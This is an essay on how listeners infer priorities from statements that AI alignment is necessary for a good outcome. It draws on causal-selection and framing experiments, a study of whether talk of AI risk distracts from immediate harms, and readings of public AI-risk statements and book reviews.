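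Other participants saw an office with a motion detector. The boss had told one of two employees to stay away that morning, but both came in and the detector went off. Here the unexpected cause was an employee breaking a rule rather than an unlikely event.

When the outcome needed both causes, 89% of participants named the unexpected one. When either was enough, only 32% did.

Participants then acted as listeners. They saw a similar scene, but without the information about which ball was unlikely to get through or which employee had to stay away. They learned that someone called Ben had explained the outcome by naming one of the two causes, and they moved a slider to show which version of the scene they thought Ben had seen. The slider ran from 0 ("definitely the expected cause") to 100 ("definitely the unexpected cause"), with 50 meaning "unsure". When the outcome needed both causes, the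 average was 84.6, so listeners were fairly confident that Ben had named the unexpected cause. When either cause was enough, the average was 41.4, which leans only slightly toward the expected cause.

The table shows how closely people's inferences followed their own choices as speakers.

| Scene | What the outcome needed | Named the unexpected cause themselves | Thought Ben had named the unexpected cause |
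|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | Both | 93% | 90% |
| Balls | Either | 27% | 43% |
| Office | Both | 87% | 91% |
| Office | Either | 37% | 41% |

A second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the problem. Participants knew which cause was unexpected but not whether the outcome had needed both causes. When Ben named the unexpected cause, they leaned towards thinking the outcome had needed both, with an average rating of 74.1 on a scale where 100 meant "definitely both". When he named the expected cause, the average was 27.3.

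This second result runs counter to the inference from "necessary" to "sufficient". If it carries over, a listener who already believes that alignment is the hardest condition to meet, and who hears a future historian say that things went well because people solved alignment, will tend to conclude that alignment was not enough by itself. So people can hear a condition as the main bottleneck without hearing it as sufficient.

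The 89% figure may be somewhat high. In *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (2025), Ozdemir and Walker ran three similar experiments with 179 adults, in which spinning stars powered a music box or fans pushed balls towards a goal. When the outcome needed both causes, 78%, 67% and 71% of adults named the less likely one, though the 67% was not reliably different from chance.

They also tested children aged five to seven. In the first two experiments, nearly all the children named the more likely cause. In each experiment, 16 to 24 of the 36 children first answered "both", which was true, and the experimenter had to press them to choose. Adults in these experiments couldn't answer "both", so the percentages measure which cause people name when they have to name one, not how often they would single one out if they could decline.

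### Why a helpful speaker names the bottleneck

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) offers a mathematical model of why speakers choose the explanations they do. In one of its examples, a thatched house catches fire during a drought, and Bob asks Alice why. Bob knows about the roof and the drought, but he doesn't know whether such a fire needs a thatched roof, a drought, both, or either one. Alice knows that it needs both.

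Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of houses in the area are thatched and that there is a drought 80% of the time. The model has three stages:

1. **A literal listener** takes Alice's words at face value. "Because the roof was thatched" would be false only if the drought alone had caused the fire, so he rules that out and keeps the other three possibilities. He now has more reason to think that roofs matter than that droughts do.
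2. **A speaker** considers what such a listener would do with each answer. Harding and colleagues imagine that he has to pick one factor to change, and scores a point if changing it would change whether a house burns. If Alice mentions the roof, he will pick the roof, which works whenever there is a drought, or 80% of the time. If she mentions the drought, he will pick the drought, which works only for thatched houses, or 20% of the time. So she mentions the roof.
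3. **A pragmatic listener** knows that speakers choose this way. If he knows that the fire needed both conditions but not which one was rarer, he can conclude from Alice's answer that it was the thatched roof.

The last stage uses the same formula as the model of conditionals by Grusdt and colleagues.

The 80% and 20% in the second stage come from the arithmetic that identifies the least likely condition as the main bottleneck, which Kirfel and colleagues apply to their two balls. Making sure that the unlikely ball gets through, rather than stopping it, raises the chance of success by 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for the likely ball. A speaker who wants to be useful will therefore name the main bottleneck, and a listener who expects her to be useful will assume that the condition she names is the main bottleneck.

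A helpful speaker names whichever of two conditions makes the bigger difference to success. That is the less likely condition when success needs both, and the more likely one when either is enough. The listener can therefore act on the named condition without knowing how the two fit together.

Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, in *Do as I explain* (2024), tested this idea on 590 people with an imaginary game show. In one version, a team scores a point only if a blue switch and an orange switch both turn on. The blue switch turns on by itself 80% of the time and the orange one 20%. Both have just turned on, and the participant's teammate is about to choose one switch to turn on by hand in the next round. The teammate doesn't know these probabilities and asks, "Why did we score a point in the last round?"

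Participants could name the blue switch, name the orange switch or say that both explanations were equally good. Across twelve versions of the game, they tended to name whichever switch would be best to act on. The best switch was not always the unlikely one, because the versions differed in the team's goal and in what the teammate could do. Participants chose "equally good" more often when explaining than when picking which switch they themselves would act on. Because both switches were causes, the researchers conclude that speakers trade usefulness against accuracy.

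Their fitted model predicts that, in the version above, 53% of speakers will name the unlikely switch, 9% the likely one, and 38% neither in particular. Of the speakers who single out one switch, then, about 85% will name the unlikely one. So a listener can still infer a great deal from which condition a speaker names, even when speakers are free to say "both".

### The update in numbers

Suppose a good outcome from AI needs two conditions, alignment and international coordination. A listener has no idea which is less likely to be met, so he gives each a 50% chance of being the less likely one. An expert then names alignment as what the good outcome depends on. If the listener assumes that experts choose like the participants who named the unexpected cause 89% of the time, the calculation is:

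- The chance that alignment is the less likely condition and the expert names it is 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.445.
- The chance that coordination is the less likely condition and the expert names alignment anyway is 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055.
- The chance that alignment is the less likely condition, given that she named it, is 0.445 / (0.445 + 0.055) = 0.89.

The listener has gone from 50% to 89% without hearing any facts about how hard alignment or coordination is. With the 67% from Ozdemir and Walker's second experiment instead, he would reach only 67%. As with conditionals, the result also depends on where the listener starts. One who began at 20% would end at about 67% even with the higher rate.

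These numbers apply to explanations of success, while the usual warning is about losing. If winning needs both alignment and coordination, failing at either is enough to lose. The experiments suggest that when either cause is enough, people tend to name the more likely one. The more likely failure is in the condition that is less likely to be met, so people would tend to name the same bottleneck whether they were explaining success or failure.

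In some trials of Ozdemir and Walker's experiments, a music box that needed two spinning stars stayed silent because neither spun, and adults chose which star to blame. Either star's failure to spin was enough to cause the silence. Across all the cases where either cause was enough, including these, 79%, 86% and 79% of adults named the more expected cause. The results for silence and music didn't differ reliably.

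However, listeners may infer less from an explanation of failure. In the billiard-ball and office experiment, 68% of speakers named the expected cause when either cause was enough, but listeners' average of 41.4 was close to "unsure". If this carries over to AI, "we won because we solved alignment" should suggest that alignment was the bottleneck more strongly than "we lost because we didn't solve alignment" does. The warning "unless we solve alignment, we lose" mentions a loss but also presents alignment as necessary for winning, and no experiment here shows which pattern it follows.

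### Is the listener making a mistake?

There is a good case that the listener is reasoning well. Nobody can list everything an outcome depends on, so the choice of what to mention carries information. If speakers usually pick the condition least likely to be met, a listener who assumes so will usually be right. When somebody asks what stands between us and a good outcome, a speaker who thinks coordination is the harder problem but mentions only alignment gives that listener poor guidance.

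That defence works only if the speaker chose the condition for the right reason. Harding and colleagues discuss the philosopher Hanson's example of a road death. A physician attributes it to "multiple haemorrhage", a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four could be right. It would be silly to conclude from the planner's answer that the shrubbery was the least likely of the conditions that led to the death.

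Specialists on AI can choose in the same way. An alignment researcher will talk about alignment, a biological weapons researcher about misuse, and a diplomat about treaties. Each may be naming a necessary condition. If the alignment researcher would have named alignment whether or not it was the least likely condition, the listener learns nothing from her choice about which condition is least likely. In the calculation above, both chances of her naming it become 1, so the listener should stay at 50%.

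The listener often won't know why a speaker named alignment. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that she is a specialist who always names it and an even chance that she chooses like the participants in the experiment. She would then name alignment 94.5% of the time if it were the less likely condition and 55.5% of the time if it weren't. He should therefore be 63% confident that alignment is the less likely condition, instead of 89%.

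The mistake grows when a listener hears from several specialists. If two people independently choose which condition to name based on how likely each one is, and both name alignment, he should be 98% sure that alignment is the less likely one. If both are alignment researchers who would have named it anyway, he should stay at 50%. A conference panel of ten alignment researchers could therefore leave an audience almost certain that alignment is the less likely condition, even though none of them has claimed this.

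A researcher who took up alignment because she thought it was the main bottleneck reveals that opinion when she names alignment. But people also choose fields because they are good at them, enjoy them or were offered a job. Even a researcher who chose by importance may have done so years ago and since learned much more about alignment than about coordination, and she needs to know about both to judge which condition is less likely to be met.

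Harding and colleagues explain Hanson's example differently, by what each speaker's audience needs to know. They suggest that readers imagine the physician writing an autopsy report, the barrister addressing a jury and the carriage-builder talking to engineers who will design the next model. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, she shouldn't answer by describing internal injuries. On this view, her occupation matters mainly because readers infer from it who is listening and what they have to decide.

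Listeners also have reason for caution because a speaker may stress a condition that the audience can change, whether or not it is the main bottleneck. In a variant of the house fire, Bob owns a thatched house himself and is deciding whether to replace the roof. Alice should mention the roof because he can do something about it, however rare or common thatched roofs are. A speaker may likewise stress alignment to machine-learning engineers because they can work on alignment and can't negotiate a treaty. The engineers would be right to take this as advice about their own work. But if a newspaper repeats the remark to legislators, who can negotiate a treaty, the legislators may wrongly conclude that alignment is the bottleneck for everyone.

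A speaker may also name only one cause because she is short of time. Harding and colleagues imagine two roommates who have both drunk Bob's milk. If naming both takes enough extra effort, a speaker will name just one, and she won't care which. A slogan or a ten-second television clip may have room for only one condition, so the listener should infer less from the omission of the others than he would after an hour's lecture.

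Finally, a speaker may name a condition because she thinks somebody is to blame. In the office experiment, listeners concluded that the employee whom Ben named was the one who had broken the boss's rule, about as readily as other listeners concluded that a ball was unlikely to get through. "The disaster happened because the company didn't align its model" could suggest that the company neglected a duty. That claim about responsibility could be true even if alignment was the easiest condition to meet.

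Researchers disagree about how much of causal selection is about blame. Some think people name the rule-breaker because they want to hold that person responsible. Others think unexpected events make people imagine how things could have gone differently. The results with billiard balls are hard to explain by blame alone, since people don't blame balls. Whatever the source of the habit, listeners can draw inferences from it as long as speakers share it. Kirfel and colleagues note that the inferences would work just as well if everybody had the opposite preferences and listeners knew it.

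Whether the listener is at fault depends largely on what he knows about the speaker. It's reasonable to hear a claim about the bottleneck when a generalist names alignment after comparing all the conditions, but not when the speaker is plainly an alignment researcher talking about her own work. Kirfel and colleagues expect listeners to take a speaker's known habits into account, but they didn't test this. Their participants knew nothing about Ben beyond the explanation he chose.

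People may rely too heavily on explanations. In *Show and tell* (2023), Nam, Hughes and colleagues asked 156 people to work out how three lights on a device affected one another. Some watched which lights came on, some read explanations such as "B activated because A activated", and some did both. An ideal reasoner would have done better with both kinds of evidence than with explanations alone, but the participants didn't. For 48 of the 53 people who had both, a model that ignored what they had seen predicted their answers better than one that used it. The participants were learning how a device was wired, not which condition was least likely, but an audience might similarly give too much weight to the condition that speakers keep naming and too little to what it can observe about how coordination is going.

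### Conditions that lie in the future

In all of these experiments on naming causes, people explain past events, whereas a policy warning is about the future. Henne and colleagues came closest to this case by asking people what *will* cause an outcome.

In the first experiment, 275 participants watched videos in which two balls collided and one of them headed for a goal, sometimes past a paddle that could block its way. Before each video, participants learned a rule, for example that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was supposed to block a tube. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal. Participants then completed the sentence "________ will cause the ball to reach the goal" by choosing the collision, the paddle, the tube or some other event.

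Participants were more likely to choose a factor when it broke the rule in all three videos. Breaking the rule multiplied the odds of choosing a factor by about 14 and 9 in two of the videos, and by under 3 in the third. People also preferred the rule-breaking factor in three further experiments. So people single out an unexpected cause even when they don't yet know the outcome.

This evidence doesn't apply directly to a warning about AI. When participants answered, the balls had already collided and the paddle had already moved or stayed still, so only the outcome was in the future. When someone says "unless we solve alignment, we lose", the conditions are in the future too, since people have yet to solve alignment or achieve coordination. The factors in the videos were also unexpected because they broke a rule, not because they were improbable. Henne and colleagues studied which cause people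 name, not what a listener infers from hearing it. None of the experiments described here tests what listeners infer when a speaker names one of several conditions that people have yet to meet.

The wording also differs. Participants in these studies chose explanations with "because" or predictions with "will cause", whereas the warning uses "unless". Kirfel and colleagues suspect that people interpret conditionals similarly to explanations, by considering why a speaker would say them, but they leave this to future research.

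The speakers in the experiments also knew the odds. Ben had seen which barrier let most balls through, and the game-show players knew how often each switch turned on. Nobody has comparable figures for alignment or coordination, and experts disagree about both. When an expert names alignment, a listener can directly infer only that *she* thinks it is the less likely condition. If he thinks such judgements are right 70% of the time, the update in the earlier example raises his probability that alignment is the less likely condition from 50% to about 66%, rather than 89%, even if she isn't a specialist and chose with care.

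## From emphasis to priority: what framing experiments show

A legislator who hears two hours of testimony about alignment may come away wanting to fund it ahead of everything else, even if she infers nothing from what the witnesses left out. She may already have known about misuse and international coordination, and the testimony may not have changed how likely she thinks each is to be handled well, but it has made alignment count for more when she thinks about AI.

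Emphasis framing, or issue framing, is political scientists' term for changing people's opinions by stressing one consideration without offering new facts about it. If warnings about AI have this effect, people could come to treat alignment as the top priority without concluding that it is the main bottleneck.

### Two effects with one name

"Framing" also refers to a different effect, equivalency framing, in which a speaker describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. Slothuus (2008) distinguishes the two effects in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*. The standard example of equivalency framing comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who described a programme against a disease either as saving 200 people out of 600 or as letting 400 of them die. Anyone who likes the programme under one description and dislikes it under the other is inconsistent.

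"Unless we solve alignment, we lose" and "we win only if we solve alignment" are logically equivalent, as long as winning and losing are the only possible outcomes. "Unless we achieve international coordination, we lose" is a different claim. A speaker who believes all three sentences and chooses one about alignment is choosing what to emphasise, and a listener who responds differently to the sentence about coordination isn't inconsistent. Evidence that people respond differently to equivalent wordings such as "saved" and "die" is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a speaker stresses one of several true conditions.

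### More weight, same belief

A simple formula shows how emphasis could change an opinion while leaving beliefs alone. Suppose someone judges a proposal on two considerations. Let v1 and v2 be how good or bad she thinks the proposal is on each, and w1 and w2 the weights she gives them:

opinion = w1 × v1 + w2 × v2

Suppose a resident thinks a new housing development would be good for the local economy (+4) and bad for the environment (−6). If she weights the two equally, her opinion is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, and she opposes the development. If a speaker gets her to give the economy a weight of 0.7 and the environment 0.3, her opinion becomes 2.8 − 1.8 = +1, and she supports it. Her beliefs about the development's effects haven't changed. Persuasion in the ordinary sense would change one of her ratings (the v's), for example by convincing her that the development will create more jobs than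 she thought.

Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, argued that news frames affect opinion by changing how much weight people give to different considerations. They showed participants one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which treated it either as a matter of free speech or as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. The two groups also differed in how important they thought public order was.

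The researchers tested a competing explanation, that a story works by bringing an idea to mind and people use whatever they think of first. They found no difference in how readily the two groups thought of free speech or public order. The participants had apparently judged how much each value mattered. A second experiment, using a simulated electronic news service, gave the same results.

Druckman (2001), in *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, largely repeated that second experiment with student participants and a rally planned for San Diego State University. The two articles shared a paragraph on the Klan's constitutional rights and on violence at earlier rallies, but differed in the headline, the opening question, the picture and a closing quotation from "one observer". Eighteen people read each version on what looked like the website of *The New York Times*. Those who read the public safety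 article were less willing to allow the rally than those who read the other version (p = 0.02, testing only for a difference in the predicted direction).

On a seven-point scale, they also rated opposing racism as more important than the other group did, 6.67 against 5.61. They rated free speech slightly lower, 6.06 against 6.61, though a gap that size could easily be chance in such a small sample. Their ratings of campus safety, which the article stressed, were not reliably higher. Druckman attributes this partly to most participants rating safety as very important whichever article they read. People who already think alignment is vital may likewise have little room to rate it higher.

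This experiment is hard to apply to the alignment warning because its readers saw one value ranked above the other, not just emphasised. The observer in the public safety article ends by saying that safety "must be our top priority", and the one in the free speech article says that the right to speak takes precedence over fears about what could happen. "Unless we solve alignment, we lose" contains no ranking, so it is closer to a story that dwells on safety and leaves readers to decide how much safety matters. That kind of emphasis could have a smaller effect.

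### When beliefs change too

Slothuus doubted that emphasis affects only the weights. A reader who has never thought of a rally as a threat to public order has to acquire that idea before she can give it more weight.

He tested this on students at Danish folk high schools, which offer courses without degrees. Two groups read newspaper articles about a government plan to cut welfare payments after six months, one stressing getting people into jobs and the other stressing poverty. Both articles gave the same details of the plan and mentioned the opposing argument. A control group read about terrorism. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the plan was 0.55 after the jobs article, 0.36 after the poverty article and 0.44 in the control group.

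Readers of the jobs article gave more weight to work incentives (0.78 against 0.70), as Nelson and colleagues would predict. But they were also more inclined to think that people on welfare had themselves to blame (0.46 against 0.39), which is a belief about the world. When Slothuus controlled for both kinds of change, the gap in support between the two groups shrank from 0.19 to 0.11.

How this worked depended on how much participants knew about politics. Among the most knowledgeable, the articles affected only the weights. Among those with moderate knowledge, they affected both weights and beliefs, and the effect on support was about twice as large. Slothuus found no reliable effect on the least knowledgeable or on people with strong views about economic equality. Each group had only 49 to 92 people, so the differences between them are uncertain.

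The articles may also have done more than emphasise. In the jobs article, a minister says that some people categorically refuse to take a job, while in the poverty article, a social services official says that most welfare recipients are highly motivated. These are opposing claims about the belief that changed. Real advocates also make claims as well as emphasise. Someone who stresses alignment for an hour will also give reasons to think that it is hard, and those reasons may be good. This experiment can't show what happens when a listener gets the emphasis without the reasons, as in a headline.

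If the pattern carries over, AI specialists who hear the warning would at most give alignment more weight. A journalist who follows the subject casually might also come to believe that alignment is less likely to be achieved than coordination, and conclude for that reason that alignment is the main bottleneck.

### Who is speaking, and who answers back

Druckman's experiments suggest that the effect of framing depends on who is speaking, though many political scientists have worried that it lets politicians and the media push opinion around at will. Another 34 participants read the same articles about the Klan on what looked like the website of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid that students in a separate test had rated as neither knowledgeable nor trustworthy. Their willingness to allow the rally barely differed between the two versions. Yet 82% could recall which theme their article had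 stressed, compared with 78% of those who read it under the *Times* logo, so they hadn't skipped the text.

His other experiment used two statements about federal aid to the poor, one saying that more aid would help people who needed it and the other that it would increase government spending. When participants thought the statement came from Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those who read about need supported aid more than those who read about spending. When they thought it came from the talk-show host Jerry Springer, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

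Powell's statements also seemed to change how much importance people gave to the well-being of the poor, but not what they believed more aid would do. But only 41 people answered those questions about Powell, so Druckman could have missed a change in belief as large as the one Slothuus found.

Druckman concludes that people look to sources they trust for guidance on what matters, rather than simply being manipulated. As with naming causes, the risk is that an audience that trusts an alignment researcher about alignment will also trust her on whether alignment matters more than arms control.

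A source's politics can matter as well as its expertise. *Who Said What?* (Hartman and Weber, 2009) used the Klan rally again, with 274 people in its first experiment. Among people who identified strongly as liberal or conservative, a frame changed opinions only when it came from a source on their own side.

Most of these studies gave each participant one frame, but in public life people hear several. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) exposed people to competing frames about urban growth and an extremist rally. They found that competition changed the influence of framing without removing it, and that a frame's strength mattered more than how often people met it. Slothuus reports, though, that the study's least knowledgeable participants sometimes missed a frame the first time and picked it up when they met it again.

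Framing may not move opinion in the intended direction when people have already taken sides on an issue. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration and found that voters fell back on their existing party loyalties, regardless of which side the frame favoured. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined the results of political framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour.

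For years, few people had heard of alignment and fewer had a settled opinion about it, so it was the kind of subject on which framing works best. As AI becomes an ordinary political issue, with parties and rival experts on each side, any one speaker's emphasis should matter less.

### The charge of distraction

Participants in these experiments have to decide for or against a single proposal, so when one consideration gains weight, another loses it. Outside the experiments, a person can become more worried about one problem without becoming less worried about any other. The best-known complaint about warnings of AI catastrophe is that they raise concern about a distant disaster and lower concern about harms happening now.

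*Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. He reports that the editors called the warnings "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. A week after the editorial, *The Washington Post* quoted critics who said that people worried about AI catastrophe were obsessed with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

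Price's main reply is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates this rule of risk management with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

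Price suggests a far stricter standard for a technology that might kill everyone. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. By that standard, someone would need to be extremely confident that the danger was tiny before dismissing it. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had the expertise to be that confident when leading AI scientists disagreed.

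An obvious objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price grants the point in general but says it doesn't apply here, because experts give an AI disaster a probability that is far from tiny.

Price's argument is a good answer to anyone who says the danger isn't worth discussing. It is a weaker answer to the charge of distraction, because talk about a risk that deserves serious attention can still take attention from something else. Price briefly responds to this charge by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He argues that regulators will have to deal with both and that decisions made now may limit what anyone can do later. These are reasons to care about both, but they don't show that people who hear about one keep caring about the other, which researchers can measure.

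### Testing the charge

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did measure it, in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

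Participants in the three main groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its immediate harms to society, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

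Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The researchers used three kinds of question:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that the question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so they added the other two and used all three in the third experiment.

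The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value allows for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested. A value below 0.05 counts as significant by the usual standard.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
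| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, concern about those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven changes in that concern were positive, although only one of those was significant.

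The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed significance after adjustment. Those participants thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as *Nature*'s editors would have predicted. But the fall didn't reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement rather than one drawn at random from each category. The third experiment's p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the ten-point scales, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points in any of those three ratings is unlikely, at least for headlines like these.

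Participants were also much less preoccupied with extinction than one might expect if talk of it distracts people from immediate harms. In the third experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and immediate harms as more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. This pattern held even in the group that had just read five headlines about catastrophe.

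This is the most direct evidence on the subject, and it counts against the claim that reading about AI catastrophe makes the public care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. But participants saw five headlines only once and reported their concern in the same survey. Years of coverage could have a different effect, and opinions about AI may have changed since the first half of 2024.

### Worry, attention and money

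Psychologists who study climate change call the idea behind the charge the "finite pool of worry". It holds that people can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The Covid-19 pandemic was a far stronger test of this idea than a few headlines could be. *The effect of a finite pool of worry and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen et al., 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the pandemic, and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen.

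Attention may behave differently from worry. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry did not show a matching fall. The same pattern seems plausible for AI, because newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time, whatever the people involved are worried about.

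Money and legislative time can therefore shift away from immediate harms even if nobody's concern about them falls. Suppose a committee has 100 hours for AI and divides them between existential risks and immediate harms in proportion to its members' concern about each. If their concern is 4 out of 10 for existential risks and 8 for immediate harms, immediate harms get 67 hours. If a campaign raises concern about existential risks to 5 and concern about immediate harms stays at 8, immediate harms get 62 hours, five fewer than before. A survey like the one by Hoes and Gilardi would detect no distraction, because concern about immediate harms did not fall.

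But the total could also grow. If the campaign also persuades the committee to spend 120 hours on AI, immediate harms get 74 hours, more than they had at the start. To know whether warnings of catastrophe take resources from immediate harms, we therefore need to know whether they enlarge the total. That would take records of budgets, hearings and staff time, because surveys of concern don't measure it.

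The experiments on distraction also concern rival risks, and alignment and coordination aren't rivals in the same sense. Someone can worry about biased algorithms without having any view on extinction. But alignment and coordination are both necessary for the same outcome, so the value of working on one depends on how likely people are to achieve the other.

Suppose a listener thinks that a good outcome needs both alignment and coordination, that the two are independent, and that each has a 50% chance of success. Raising either chance by 10 percentage points adds 5 points to the chance of a good outcome. Then a warning convinces him that alignment has only a 30% chance. Raising the chance of alignment by 10 points still adds 5 points, but doing the same for coordination now adds only 3, because coordination helps only if alignment also succeeds. He is no less worried about coordination than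 before, but he now has good reason to give it lower priority.

When several conditions must all be met, a warning about one can lower the priority of another without distracting anyone. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the listener had good reason to lower his estimate from 50% to 30%, or was only responding to how often he heard the word "alignment". None of these framing experiments can distinguish the two cases. A researcher could start by giving people the same facts about alignment, misuse and coordination, and varying only which one a speaker stresses. Participants would then estimate the chance of meeting each condition and divide a fixed budget among the three.

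## Statements about AI alignment: what was said, what was heard and what was meant

People who warn publicly about AI usually say more than that alignment is necessary. Many say outright that too few researchers work on it or that it deserves far more money, and a listener who hears this in their warnings has understood them correctly. To tell whether someone misheard a warning, we need the speaker's exact words, someone else's restatement of them, and the speaker's other claims.

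### "A global priority"

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) describes as the three most cited living scientists in AI.

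The signatories did claim priority, so readers who heard that heard correctly. But they wrote "a" priority, not "the" priority, and "alongside" puts AI on a list of dangers without ranking them. Someone who concluded that AI matters more than pandemics would be adding a claim the signatories didn't make.

The sentence also doesn't mention alignment. A biologist who thinks extinction would most likely come from a terrorist using a perfectly obedient AI to design a virus could have signed it. It therefore makes no claim about whether alignment is necessary, though it makes a stronger claim about priority than "unless we solve alignment, we lose" does.

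*The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the statement accurately. Bensinger and colleagues then add their own view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". A hurried reader could assume the signatories share that view, but signing didn't commit them to it, since someone who puts the risk at 5% could also sincerely sign.

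### "Nobody's on the ball"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, put the risk at about 5% over 20 years and called that "incredibly high". In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he compared roughly 300 alignment researchers with at least 100,000 machine learning researchers. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were working on how to align superhuman systems. He also thought that most existing research was either too theoretical or unlikely to work on AI more capable than its supervisors.

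He concluded that the world's best machine-learning researchers should work on alignment, with billion-dollar projects on the scale of the moon landing. So he openly claimed that alignment was neglected and deserved much more effort, and he also said it was solvable.

Aschenbrenner didn't say that alignment would be enough. He calls an AI aligned if it reliably does what its operator tells it to do, even if the operator wants as many paperclips as possible. He also calls misuse "a real problem" and worries about global authoritarianism, but he says so in a footnote. He adds there that misuse resembles problems societies already face, and that they could deal with it, for example by using police AIs to make other AIs obey the law. Those police AIs would also have to be aligned. Readers who conclude that he sees alignment as the main bottleneck are probably right about him, though he never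 compares the chances of achieving it with those of meeting any other condition.

Others describe the whole field in similar terms. The essay *Is AI Alignment Enough?* opens by complaining that virtually everyone in AI safety seems to think of alignment work as "the key" to a safe future. "The key" could mean that alignment is necessary, that it is enough, or that it matters most. It would be fair to say that Aschenbrenner thinks alignment matters most, but unfair to say that he thinks it is enough. The essay names nobody who holds the view it criticizes, so readers can't check which of these meanings the critic heard.

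### "If anyone builds it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI left a condition of their thesis out of the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the full thesis, which Lawfare quotes, they predict that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI.

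That thesis implies that we survive only if nobody builds superintelligence with today's techniques. It doesn't imply that we survive if nobody builds it, since a nuclear war could still kill us, or that superintelligence built with much better techniques would be safe. A listener who hears "if" as "if and only if" will infer one or both of these claims.

The reviews differ in how much of the thesis's condition about techniques they keep. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* calls the book's title only "a partial summary" and quotes the thesis in full. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that AI companies are trying to build such a system right now and that success "will mean the end of life on Earth". It omits the words about techniques, but "right now" implies them.

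*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sums up the story behind it as "Our only hope is not to try." This goes further than the book's thesis, because people might find better techniques and then try. The summary follows from the thesis only if nobody will find those techniques in time. Yudkowsky and Soares do seem to believe that for practical purposes, so the review still represents their view fairly.

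Someone who has seen only the book's title is worse placed to know about the condition, because the cover has no room for it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in their retrospective, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026, where anyone watching could have read the cover.

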